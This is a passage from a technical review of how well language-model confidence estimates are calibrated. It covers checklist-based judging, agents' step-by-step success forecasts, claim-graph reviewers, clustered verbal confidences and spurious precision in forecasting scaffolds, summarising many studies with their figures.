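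A checklist can still help. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was asked only for an overall verdict on the security reports, it passed every report that left out an important finding, because nothing told it to check for completeness. Results with older models were also mixed. In *Judge Anything*, Pu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that checklists raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's exact agreement with human scores from 37% to 55% on tasks about understanding text, images, audio and video. When GPT-4o used checklists to choose between pairs of generated outputs, its agreement with humans fell from 53% to 30%.

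High accuracy can hide excessive strictness, as it can hide overconfidence. The generated list that passed 5.6% of correct reports also caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set in which 90% of reports are flawed, but only 52%, little better than chance, on an evenly split set.

Asking a model to look for faults in the checklist itself made the checklist worse. After Claude Opus 5.5 revised the handwritten list this way four times, it passed 6% to 11% of correct reports instead of 97%. Another list included an open question about whether the report had missed any other real weakness. Opus mostly deleted the question as too vague, and the share of unexpected omissions that the list caught fell from 100% to 25% or less. But one revision based on 36 reports with known verdicts raised the pass rate of a generated list from 5.6% to over 80%, and the list still caught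 everything it had caught before. Asgari and colleagues didn't collect confidence estimates, but as with recalibration, a few dozen marked examples corrected an error that further self-criticism could not.

### Scoring items together

A model can answer each item on a checklist in a separate session or answer them all in one reply. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested whether this changes the answers, using medical conversations with up to ten items each. For Qwen3 32B, 89% of individual verdicts were the same either way, but only 36% of conversations got the same verdict on every item. The second figure is lower because a single changed verdict is enough to stop a conversation from matching. If each of ten verdicts independently has an 89% chance of matching, all ten will match about 30% of the time.

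Repeating the same procedure gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so the changes aren't random noise. On scientific answers that the model scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two items to 0.36 with eight. In one example with a smaller Qwen model, joint scoring raised the comprehension score from 3 to 4 out of 5 and lowered the factual support score from 3 to 2. The model's attention weights indicate that while writing about one item, it drew on what it had already written about the others, which may explain the changes.

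Answers that change when a model scores items together aren't necessarily worse. On the medical conversations, Qwen3 32B matched GPT-4.1's verdicts 83.0% of the time when it scored items separately and 81.5% when it scored them together. The two smallest models matched GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they scored items together. GPT-4.1 is also a model, so its verdicts can be wrong, and none of these figures measures calibration.

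Newer models may be less prone to the problem. Asgari and colleagues placed the same checks in shorter and longer lists, and 2% to 4% of the answers changed, about as many as when they reran a list. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions whether their language models scored items singly or together. These tests used Claude 5.5 and other recent commercial models, while the interference study used open models from 2024 and 2025. The comparisons also differ, since Asgari and colleagues varied the length of a list and did not compare lists with single items.

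Interference between checklist items matters more when confidence is computed from the checks than when the model gives a single verdict. A program such as *VERDI*'s treats agreement among the steps as a sign that the verdict is sound. If the answer to one item influences the next, some of that agreement is not independent evidence, and the computed confidence will be too high unless it was fitted on marked examples from the same list in the same order.

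## Step-by-step confidence in agents on long tasks

An agent that searches the web or edits files may take dozens of steps, each building on earlier ones. If it misreads a name in its first search, it may spend the next ten steps reasoning from the wrong pages. Some of the uncertainty also comes from outside the model, for example when a tool returns stale data. At every step, an overseer can ask the agent how confident it is that the latest step was right and, separately, that the whole task will succeed. Researchers check the replies against *traces*, which are records of everything an agent did and the results it received.

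### Forecasts at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues asked the models for both figures at every step. They compared each step's forecast of task success with the final outcome and computed ECE over all steps. Qwen2.5 32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which need facts from more than one encyclopedia article, in at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B played ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, with up to 50 steps per game.

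A baseline fitted for comparison predicts success from the step number alone. Each cell gives ECE, Brier score and AUROC over all checkpoints.

| Run | Stated forecast | Running product of step confidences | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 / 0.251 / 0.591 | 0.084 / 0.226 / 0.630 | 0.046 / 0.228 / 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 / 0.300 / 0.533 | 0.193 / 0.221 / 0.732 | 0.021 / 0.168 / 0.755 |
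| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 / 0.595 / 0.293 | 0.093 / 0.109 / 0.662 | 0.009 / 0.089 / 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number beat the stated forecast on all three measures. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5's forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the step number did but were less well calibrated. Neither difference is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs clearly better than the step number did, which was no better than guessing because Gemini's runs were short. But the ECE of Gemini's forecasts was 0.248, about twice that of Qwen2.5's, even though Gemini answered more questions correctly (72% against 66%).

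The baseline has an advantage because it was trained on marked runs, while the models made their forecasts without them. Recalibrating the forecasts on marked runs removed most of the difference in ECE on ALFWorld but not the difference in AUROC. Llama's recalibrated forecasts had an ECE below 0.001, but their Brier score of 0.098 was the same as that of always forecasting 11%, the success rate across its checkpoints.

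The baseline has a high AUROC on ALFWorld, but it can't help an overseer decide which of two agents at step 20 to check, because it assigns every run the same probability at any given step. Its AUROC over all checkpoints is high because successful games end early, which leaves mostly failing runs at the later steps. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 probably has a related cause. Its forecasts rose from an average of roughly 60% in the first ten steps to over 80% in the last ten, when few of the remaining runs went on to succeed. That would produce a low AUROC over all steps even if Llama ranked runs sensibly at each one.

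The running product ranked runs better than the stated forecast in all three rows, but it shrinks with every step and so partly just counts them. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested this by replacing GPT-5.1's step confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1. On ALFWorld, the random products had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for the real ones. The effect was weaker on a simulated shopping site and small on a third benchmark. (Matsnev defines the score as a geometric mean, which would remove most of the effect of length, but the reported errors fit only a plain product.)

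### Overconfidence late in a run

The pooled ECE hides a large change during the runs. The table gives the mean forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points, at early and late checkpoints.

| Run | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

All four models were more overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. When an early forecast that is too low and a late one that is too high fall in the same confidence bin, the errors partly cancel. Recalibrating Qwen2.5's forecasts on all steps together cut its ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. An overseer would need to fit the correction separately for early and late steps, or at least check it separately on each.

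Late checkpoints include only runs that haven't finished, and those often fail. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 was right in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps and 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. A calibrated agent would have to lower its forecast of success because it had not finished yet. The separate reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment became less confident partway through, so late overconfidence isn't inevitable.

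On ALFWorld, by contrast, the models' confidence in individual steps was too low. Qwen3.5's was 23 points too low early on and 31 points too low at the end. The marking explains some of this, because it counted any step as right, even a useless one, unless it took the agent further from the goal. Still, an overseer can't infer the calibration of one figure from that of the other.

Lin and colleagues also located the first wrong step in each game. It came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5 and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and both models gave that step about 85% confidence on average. The agents later recovered from the mistake in about 60% of these games, but Qwen3.5 won only 10% of them and Llama 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent recovering, though runs that go wrong early may also be weaker in other ways.

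### How strongly step errors are linked

An agent's confidence can be calibrated at each step and still be miscalibrated for the whole task. The size of the error depends on how strongly success at one step correlates with success at all earlier steps. In ALFWorld, the measured correlation depended on how a successful step was defined.

| A step succeeds if | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
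| it takes the agent no further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| the game allows the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| it brings the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The estimates compare repeated runs of the same game, so differences in difficulty between games don't explain them. Even the weakest of these links matters over many steps. Under the first definition, multiplying Qwen3.5's success rates for 20 steps gives 49%, but the agent completed 20 steps without an error 62% of the time. At 50 steps, the figures are 14% and 27%.

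In a second test, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. The correlation between errors was close to zero except for mathematics problems in a shared conversation, where it was 0.089. Multiplying the stated confidences to get one for the whole chain gave an ECE of 0.36 to 0.53, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions. For those mathematics problems, overconfidence on the individual questions accounted for about 0.47 of the product's error, and dependence between questions for about 0.05.

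### Predicting failure early

Stopping a failing run early saves time and money. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence can identify such runs, using five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on research questions that took up to 80 tool calls. Stated confidence was the best of the signals tracked during a run, but its AUROC was only about 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way, before jumping to 0.85 at the end. Combining it with measures based on word probabilities didn't improve the early predictions.

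The models were also overconfident throughout. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77% and the success rate 31%, with an ECE of 0.46. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE to 0.34. This improvement does not necessarily contradict the late overconfidence in the checkpoint experiment, because the two studies line up their runs differently. Li and colleagues compare runs at the same fraction of their length, so successful runs are still included at the end. In the checkpoint experiment, most successful ALFWorld games had already finished by the last steps.

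Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On the hardest English-language question set, agents explicitly switched to a new approach in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 switches per run. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It reported 55% to 70% confidence during four searches, three of which it abandoned or reworked, and 85% once it opened a page about the right man. Across the runs, confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last switch but correlated moderately with it five steps after the switch.

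Agents are also closer to the end after their last switch and often have an answer to judge, which may make their confidence informative regardless of the switch itself. A low AUROC halfway through does not necessarily indicate a poor forecast, because even a perfect forecaster could not separate the runs well if the outcome still depends on what later searches find. However, that uncertainty would not justify stating 77% confidence when 31% of runs succeed.

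On command-line tasks, where a run is harder to abandon because its actions change files, AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. For research questions, Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the agent's final confidence and restarting if it is low. With a similar number of steps, this gave higher accuracy than making the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence fell mid-run.

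### Scoring steps or the whole task

After a run, a reviewer can score each step or give the whole run one score. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compared the two methods on grade-school maths problems, solved with a calculator in about five steps, and on conversations of about 13 questions each. A small Llama model produced the answers. For step scoring, the lowest confidence in any step was used as the confidence in the whole run. Each table cell gives the AUROC for whole-task scoring, then for step scoring.

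| Source of the confidence | Maths | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model itself | 0.556 → 0.546 | 0.502 → 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as reviewer | 0.880 → 0.670 | 0.548 → 0.665 |
| Llama model trained on marked answers | 0.843 → 0.907 | 0.689 → 0.952 |

Step scoring was better for every method on conversations. It suits them because a conversation counted as correct only if every answer was correct, so a reviewer giving one score had to notice a single mistake among 13 answers. The model got 81% of answers right but only 16% of conversations. If errors were independent and every conversation had the average length, it would have got about 6% of conversations right, so errors seem to cluster here too.

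The steps of a maths solution all lead to one result, and a capable reviewer may judge them better when it can see the complete solution. That could explain why GPT-4.1 mini did so much worse when it scored steps. The most accurate scorer in both tasks had to be trained on marked examples, and the model's own stated confidence improved little or not at all.

### Splitting success into claims

A step in a trace may be irrelevant to the result, so a reviewer can instead break down what success requires. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the agent's result satisfies the task. A model breaks this into smaller claims that are each necessary and together sufficient, and rewords general ones to fit the task. For a software fix, the first split might be "the bug is gone" and "nothing else broke". The model then attaches evidence from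 the trace to each of the smallest claims and labels that evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it, or showing that the agent never verified it. A separate call gives each claim a confidence, and a program multiplies the confidences.

In one trace, an agent successfully enrolled an employee in health insurance. The claims that it had taken each required action, such as creating the case and notifying the employee, got 93% to 96% each, which multiplied to 71%. Further claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the total to 58%. In another successful trace, the evidence included a rejected entry but not the agent's later correction, so one claim got 10% and the total fell to 8%. A human reading the graph could find and overrule that mistake, which is harder with a single unexplained number.

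King and colleagues tested the method on about 2,100 traces from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The tasks were software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified), office workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and long tasks with supplied instructions (SkillsBench). The table gives ECE, Brier score and AUROC with Qwen3.8 27B as the reviewer. The last column gives the Brier score from predicting each agent's average success rate for every task.

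| Tasks (success rate) | One direct question | Claims multiplied | Success rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (73%) | 0.18 / 0.22 / 0.66 | 0.09 / 0.20 / 0.57 | 0.20 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (39%) | 0.49 / 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.13 / 0.24 / 0.62 | 0.24 |
| SkillsBench (49%) | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.65 | 0.11 / 0.24 / 0.65 | 0.25 |

The method greatly improved calibration on the two harder benchmarks but barely changed discrimination there, and it worsened discrimination on software repairs. Its Brier scores are about the same as those from using the average success rate as the confidence for every run. The method's advantage is that it needs no graded runs, which are required to measure that success rate.

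The structure alone did little to improve calibration. On a separate development set, telling the reviewer to reason in terms of claims and evidence gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.38. Building the whole graph and then asking for one overall confidence gave 0.35, while scoring the claims separately and multiplying the scores gave 0.10.

### Why multiplication works despite dependence

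King and colleagues also combined the same claim confidences in other ways. The minimum and the lower bound in the table are the two Fréchet bounds. Each cell again lists ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

| Rule | Office workflows | Synthetic software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.51 / 0.47 / 0.71 | 0.25 / 0.28 / 0.57 |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 / 0.41 / 0.72 | 0.25 / 0.28 / 0.57 |
| Minimum | 0.28 / 0.29 / 0.72 | 0.20 / 0.26 / 0.56 |
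| Lower bound | 0.22 / 0.25 / 0.64 | 0.14 / 0.22 / 0.55 |
| Product | 0.13 / 0.22 / 0.67 | 0.11 / 0.22 / 0.55 |

The means do badly because a high confidence in one claim can offset a low one in another, even though every claim has to be true. The product has the lowest ECE of these rules on both sets, but the minimum and both means rank office workflows better. The product's advantage therefore comes from the level of its confidences.

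Mean confidence could match the success rate even if the claims are far from independent. Overconfidence in single claims raises the product of their confidences. Positive dependence between claims makes the product lower than the true chance that they all hold. Claims that the task doesn't really require also make the estimate too low, since each one reduces the product without making success less likely. For office workflows, three judging models found that on average only 42% to 64% of the sub-claims in Qwen's graphs were necessary. With Qwen as reviewer, the errors seem to cancel almost exactly. Its mean confidence was 70%, 39% and 48% on the three benchmarks, against success rates of 73%, 39% and 49%. The benchmarks mark only whole tasks, so the amount of overconfidence in single claims is unknown.

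The balance did not hold with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer. The judging models found that its graphs followed the logical rules better than Qwen's, but its mean confidence on office workflows was 15%, below the 39% success rate, and its ECE was worse than Qwen's on all three benchmarks. If multiplication worked because its assumptions held, better graphs should have improved calibration. Qwen's results carried over to traces from two other agent systems, with an ECE of 0.05 for Codex and 0.11 for Claude Code, compared with 0.19 for a direct question, but for Claude Code, AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.54.

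Recalibration also provides much of the gain. A one-parameter formula, fitted on the development set, cut the direct question's ECE from 0.49 to 0.16 on office workflows and from 0.41 to 0.14 on SkillsBench, though it didn't help on software repairs. Platt scaling, which adds an intercept, would be a stronger baseline, but King and colleagues don't report testing it. Applying the same one-parameter formula to their own method lowered its ECE to 0.07 on office workflows and 0.06 on SkillsBench.

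### The effect of asking on the agent

Traces record tool failures, abandoned searches and repairs that sets of short questions leave out. But Lin et al. and Li et al. asked for confidence throughout the runs they analysed, so their traces can't show how the same agents would have worked without being asked. King et al. had reviewers read finished traces, which allows a clean comparison of review methods but can't show whether a scaffold changes the agent's own work.

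Matsnev compares three prompts on five models. The first has the agent state its confidence at each step, and the second also includes its earlier confidence ratings. The third adds a separate score for how incomplete the user's request is, and instructs the agent to ask for clarification when that score reaches 0.5. With this prompt, an agent told only to "find me a shirt" can be sure of its next click and still report that it doesn't know the colour or size.

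Under the first prompt, GPT-5.1's final confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 on the shopping site and 0.85 on ALFWorld, but only 0.42 on a set of simulated websites. The confidence was far too high even where it ranked runs well. On the shopping site, 32% of runs succeeded and the ECE was 0.48. Every model was overconfident under every prompt.

To test the separate score, Matsnev removed details from half the requests. On ALFWorld, the share of requests that agents correctly treated as complete or incomplete rose from 58% with the first prompt to 68% with the third, averaged over the five models. On the shopping site, the share was 49% with the third prompt, no better than chance. Matsnev emphasises F1, which combines the share of incomplete requests the agent queried with the share of its queries that were justified. The third prompt's F1 on ALFWorld was 0.68, but an agent that always asked would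 score about 0.67.

Average task success fell from 28.6% with the first prompt to 27.8% with the second and 27.0% with the third. Matsnev attributes the decline to agents spending their reasoning on uncertainty instead of the task. With about 2,500 runs per prompt, a difference of 1.6 points could easily be chance. The pattern also isn't consistent, since keeping earlier confidences in view raised GPT-5.1's success on ALFWorld from 57.5% to 68.5%. All three prompts ask for a confidence, so the experiment has no runs in which the agent did the task without reporting one.

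## Whether structured answers are more precise than the evidence allows

A number has *spurious precision* when it is more precise than the information behind it supports. A scaffold can produce such numbers by doing arithmetic on a model's judgments. For example, multiplying five step confidences of 90% gives 59.049%, but most of those digits are meaningless because small errors in the steps grow in the product.

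A forecast of 63.7% has more digits than one of 99% but is less extreme. Neither extra digits nor extreme values make forecasts informative. Refinement and AUROC measure how well forecasts separate right answers from wrong ones.

Training can make a model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even when the numbers it states are too extreme. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers to a question were right. On 1,000 new trivia questions, the trained model stated either 5% or 95% on all but eight. Both numbers were too extreme, since 22% of the answers given 5% confidence were right, and 77% of those given 95%. Yet AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.554 to 0.774. Recalibration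 could correct the two numbers to 22% and 77%. The result is exploratory, because the preregistered version of the training lowered AUROC. The version that raised AUROC also reduced accuracy from 57% to 50%.

### The few numbers that models use

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that language models mostly stated confidences that were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. They suggested that models imitate how people express confidence in their training text.

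Small models use even less of the scale. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), seven open models answered 524 trivia questions and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the confidences were 95% or higher, and two of the models never went below 50%. AUROC was still between 0.527 and 0.683, because the few lower confidences carried some information. Replacing the number with ten verbal categories reduced the accuracy of five of the seven models from at least 59% to below 5%. The prompt demanded a classification without explanation, which may have led the models to skip the answer. Cacioli tested no scaffolds and notes that these models might do better with one.

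Larger models show the same clustering. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3 32B sort texts into categories, such as whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. On the film reviews, the model gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. It used at most 12 values on any of the four datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly, and the pattern held for both models with extended reasoning on or off, so longer reasoning doesn't by itself lead a model to use more of the scale.

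The habit also persists after training that rewards calibration. Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which gives a model feedback only on the numbers it states. They prove that the training signal for each number is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model says 95% on 98% of its attempts at a question, the total signal is at most 4% of the difference in expected reward between the best and worst numbers it could state. After such training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

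To address this, Wang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on examples whose confidences cover the scale evenly. Each target confidence combines the share of attempts at the question that succeeded with whether this particular attempt succeeded. Starting from the fine-tuned model improved calibration and discrimination for all five reward methods they tried. The additional confidence values helped because the targets contained information about success, not just because there were more values.

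### Whether finer numbers separate answers better

Merdjanovska and colleagues also tested a way to get a finer-grained confidence from the same reply. When a model writes "95", it has assigned a probability to every digit it could have written in each position. The method uses these probabilities to average the numbers the model could have written. For example, if the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second was certain to be 5, the confidence would be 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 85 = 92. With this method, Qwen3 32B's confidences took at least 630 different values on each dataset, instead of at most 12.

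The table compares several sources of confidence for Qwen3 32B, averaged over the four datasets. The second column shows how many answers had one of the five most common values.

| Source of the confidence | In the five most common values | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0% | 0.482 | 0.223 |
| Probability the model assigned to its chosen category | 0% | 0.623 | 0.283 |
| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.661 | 0.235 |
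| Stated confidence, averaged over digits | 1% | 0.670 | 0.234 |
| Two guesses, each with a confidence | 93% | 0.689 | 0.202 |

Averaging over digits gave far more distinct values but raised AUROC by only 0.009 and barely changed ECE. Asking for two guesses, a simple scaffold, improved both measures more, although its confidences clustered as heavily as before. Random numbers took many values and carried no information, yet their ECE was slightly lower than that of the stated confidence.

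Finer values help an overseer set a threshold. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, an overseer using the stated confidences would have to reject the least confident 39.7% of answers, compared with 28.1% using the averaged ones. This benefit depends on the target, because rejecting 23.6% by stated confidence already gave 97.9% accuracy. Averaging also requires digit probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

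Forecasts can also be finer-grained without being more informative. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* compared stated forecasts with the probability a model assigned to the word "Yes" after writing a rationale. The word probability can take almost any value. For Llama 3.3 70B, the word probabilities were more extreme than the stated forecasts and had a higher calibration error (ECE 0.265 against 0.119), but they separated events that happened from events that didn't about equally well (AUROC 0.656 against 0.655).

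A developer could also tell a model to avoid round numbers. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a warning against bias towards round numbers as one of their 37 forecasting prompts. Its Brier score was 0.011 worse than the control's, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their published results don't show whether the forecasts became less round. Even if they did, changing 60% to 63% helps only if the model has some reason to prefer 63%, which the warning doesn't provide.

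### A probability of 0.99999 from 39 causal chains

Scaffolds that combine evidence by formula can produce numbers that a model would rarely state. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system that combines evidence this way. A model reads documents and extracts causal links, in which one thing causes, enables or prevents another, each with a strength between 0 and 1. A program then looks for chains of links that lead to the subject of the question. It gives each chain a score, Φ, by multiplying the strengths of its links, with a discount for evidence that is old or only distantly connected.

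The program then separates the chains that support the event from those that oppose it and combines each group with a formula called *noisy-OR*:

$$p^{+}=1-\prod_{\text{for}}(1-\Phi),\qquad p^{-}=1-\prod_{\text{against}}(1-\Phi)$$

This treats each chain as an independent way for the evidence to hold, so p⁺ is the chance that at least one supporting chain does. The odds of the event are

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{1+p^{+}}{1-p^{+}}\times\frac{1-p^{-}}{1+p^{-}}$$

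apart from a limit that keeps the probability from reaching exactly 0 or 1. With no evidence, or equally strong evidence on both sides, the probability is 50%. Finally, the program averages this probability with the model's own forecast, giving the formula a weight of at most 0.60.

Liu and colleagues give the example of forecasting whether IBM would launch an AI product called "Sovereign Core" by 28 February 2026. DeepSeek-V3 gave the launch a 35% chance on its own and 60% with CHAIN's evidence in its prompt. The program found 34 chains for the launch and 5 against, and combined them into a probability of 99.999%. The final forecast was 84%, a weighted average with a weight of 0.6 on the combined probability from the chains and 0.4 on the model's 60% estimate. IBM did launch the product.

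A probability of 0.99999, taken literally, means that only one such forecast in 100,000 would be wrong. Liu and colleagues' reported percentages imply 128 questions in each of eight test sets, about a thousand in all, which is far too few to check that claim.

The number of chains matters much more here than the strength of any one of them. If every chain scored only 0.3, the formula would still give 0.99997, because with 34 chances of 30%, at least one chain almost certainly holds. If those 34 chains amounted to ten independent pieces of evidence, the result would be 0.86, or odds of about 6 to 1 instead of about 34,000 to 1.

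Liu and colleagues try to handle dependence by dropping any chain that shares too many links with a stronger one before combining the chains on each side. But unlike LEAP's grouping, this check compares links rather than sources, so two chains from the same press release may both count in full. The chains in the example also led to IBM as a company, so some may have concerned its AI business in general rather than a product with that name. The evidence could justify a forecast above 35% without justifying near certainty.

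The final forecast was still much better than the model's direct forecast, with a Brier score of 0.026 compared with 0.42. The 60% estimate scored 0.16, so about two thirds of the improvement came from giving the model the evidence, before the program combined any chains. The extra nines had little effect because the formula's weight was limited. Replacing 0.99999 with 0.99 would have lowered the final forecast only from 84% to 83.4%, and even 0.86 would have given 76%. This is only one event, though, and Liu and colleagues chose an example in which all 11 other methods they displayed gave the wrong outcome the higher probability.

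The broader results are more convincing. Averaged over eight datasets and three models, CHAIN lowered the Brier score from 0.253 to 0.202 compared with a direct forecast. The calibration term fell from 0.045 to 0.014, and refinement rose from 0.028 to 0.047, so the forecasts also distinguished better between different outcomes. Averaging five direct forecasts from DeepSeek-V3 gained far less, although it used far less text. However, CHAIN had only a small advantage over other retrieval systems that used the same collection of documents, with a Brier score of 0.226 on four datasets compared with 0.230 for the best alternative.

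Liu and colleagues also tested directly whether the exact link strengths matter. They instruct the model that link strengths "must not be rounded", so it is free to write a strength such as 0.737. Shuffling the strengths at random among the links worsened the Brier score by only 0.0002 and slightly improved ECE. Replacing each strength with 1 minus itself, so that strong links became weak, also changed the Brier score by only 0.0002, though ECE rose by 0.008. Reversing the direction of every link worsened the Brier score by 0.020.

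About half the questions had no usable chains, so these perturbations couldn't affect them, and the average change on the other half was about twice the average across all questions. Even on that half, the effect of shuffling was only roughly 0.0005. Information about what leads to what helped the system, but the unrounded strengths added almost nothing.

### The rounding test

One can test whether the last digits of a forecast carry information by rounding the forecasts and checking whether the Brier score gets worse. If 63% and 58% score no better than 60%, the extra precision added no accuracy. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) ran a version of this test on people's forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They call the accuracy gained from finer probabilities "returns to precision".

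The question came from intelligence analysis, where officials often avoid numerical probabilities on the grounds that world politics is too uncertain. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy the plan had "a fair chance". He took this to mean the odds were good.

Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament, in which participants gave numeric probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. They rounded the forecasts to match common ways of expressing uncertainty: two categories for phrases such as "we judge", three for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for the official list of terms such as "likely". Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The loss did not depend on extreme forecasts, short time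 horizons or one scoring rule, and a broad range of participants could make useful distinctions finer than these categories.

This result supports asking for numbers instead of words, but seven categories are each about 14 points wide, so it doesn't establish that people can usefully distinguish 63% from 65%. It also doesn't establish that language models can make the same distinctions as people.

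Overconfidence complicates the rounding test for models. Friedman and colleagues point out that coarser numbers could make an overconfident forecaster more accurate by pulling extreme judgments back. For example, if a model states 97% on answers that are right 80% of the time, rounding to 90% lowers the expected Brier score by 0.019. This improvement comes from reducing overconfidence, so it doesn't show whether the model's finer digits carry information. A fairer test would first recalibrate the confidences with a formula fitted on other questions and then round them. If a model already states mostly multiples of five, rounding to the nearest five changes almost none of its numbers and so reveals little.

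*Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, an online post, argues against measuring precision by rounding probabilities and prefers adding random noise to their log-odds until the score worsens. The objection to rounding is strongest for logarithmic scores, because rounding 1% to 0% brings an infinite penalty if the event happens, while the Brier score changes little. A commenter on the post similarly said that the case against rounding depends on the scoring rule, and also doubted that a set of forecasts has a single level of precision. A forecaster might reliably distinguish 1% from 3% but not 51% from 53%.

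### How many outcomes the test needs

The cost of rounding is so small that most forecasting experiments couldn't detect it. Suppose a calibrated forecast p becomes r after rounding. With o as the outcome (1 or 0), the change in its Brier score is

$$(r-o)^2-(p-o)^2=(r-p)(r+p-2o)$$

and the average change is (r − p)². When forecasts are spread evenly and the program rounds to the nearest ten points, r − p lies anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, and its average square is 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008.

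Chance makes the change on any single question much larger than that. Near 50%, its standard deviation is about the typical size of r − p, which is 0.029. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is therefore 0.029/√n. For the expected cost to equal two standard errors, n must be about 4,800. The same calculation for other rounding widths gives:

| Rounding to the nearest | Average cost in Brier score | Resolved questions needed |
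|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.0033 | 1,200 |
| 10 points | 0.0008 | 4,800 |
| 5 points | 0.0002 | 19,200 |
| 1 point | 0.000008 | 480,000 |

Even with this many questions, the measured loss from rounding would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many questions. Fewer are needed when outcomes are more predictable, and for calibrated forecasts around 90%, the figure for ten-point rounding drops to about 1,700. Several forecasts of the same event don't count as separate questions, because they share one outcome.

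Schoenegger and colleagues used 100 questions, and Bosse and colleagues' full set had 1,499. Even the 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* would be too few to detect the effect of rounding forecasts near 50% to the nearest ten points. An experiment of this size can show that a scaffold improves forecasts by 0.02, but not that the scaffold's forecast of 63% is better than 60%.

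The rounding test is much easier to run on question answering, because the answers are already known. Cacioli drew his trivia questions from a set of 17,944, which is enough to detect the loss of accuracy from ten-point rounding. Still, no study seems to have applied the test to confidences or forecasts from a scaffolded language model. Liu and colleagues' shuffling experiment comes closest, but it tested numbers inside the scaffold, not the forecasts the scaffold produced.

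### Repeating and rewording the scaffold

A developer can also check precision without knowing the outcomes, by running a scaffold several times on the same question and comparing the spread of the results with the precision of the number it reports. Suppose five runs give 62%, 71%, 58%, 67% and 60%. Their standard deviation is about 5 points, so a single report of 62% suggests more precision than the procedure has. The average, 63.6%, has a standard error of about 2.4 points, which would justify reporting "about 65%".

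Testing the precision of a forecast requires rerunning the whole scaffold, including any searches and the choice of sub-questions. If a program reuses the same 39 chains, its formula will return 0.99999 every time, but this repeats the arithmetic without testing the evidence. When Liu and colleagues replaced the model that extracts the links, the average Brier score with DeepSeek-V3 rose from 0.199 to 0.211. They don't report how far individual forecasts moved, which an overseer would need to know to judge the precision of one forecast.

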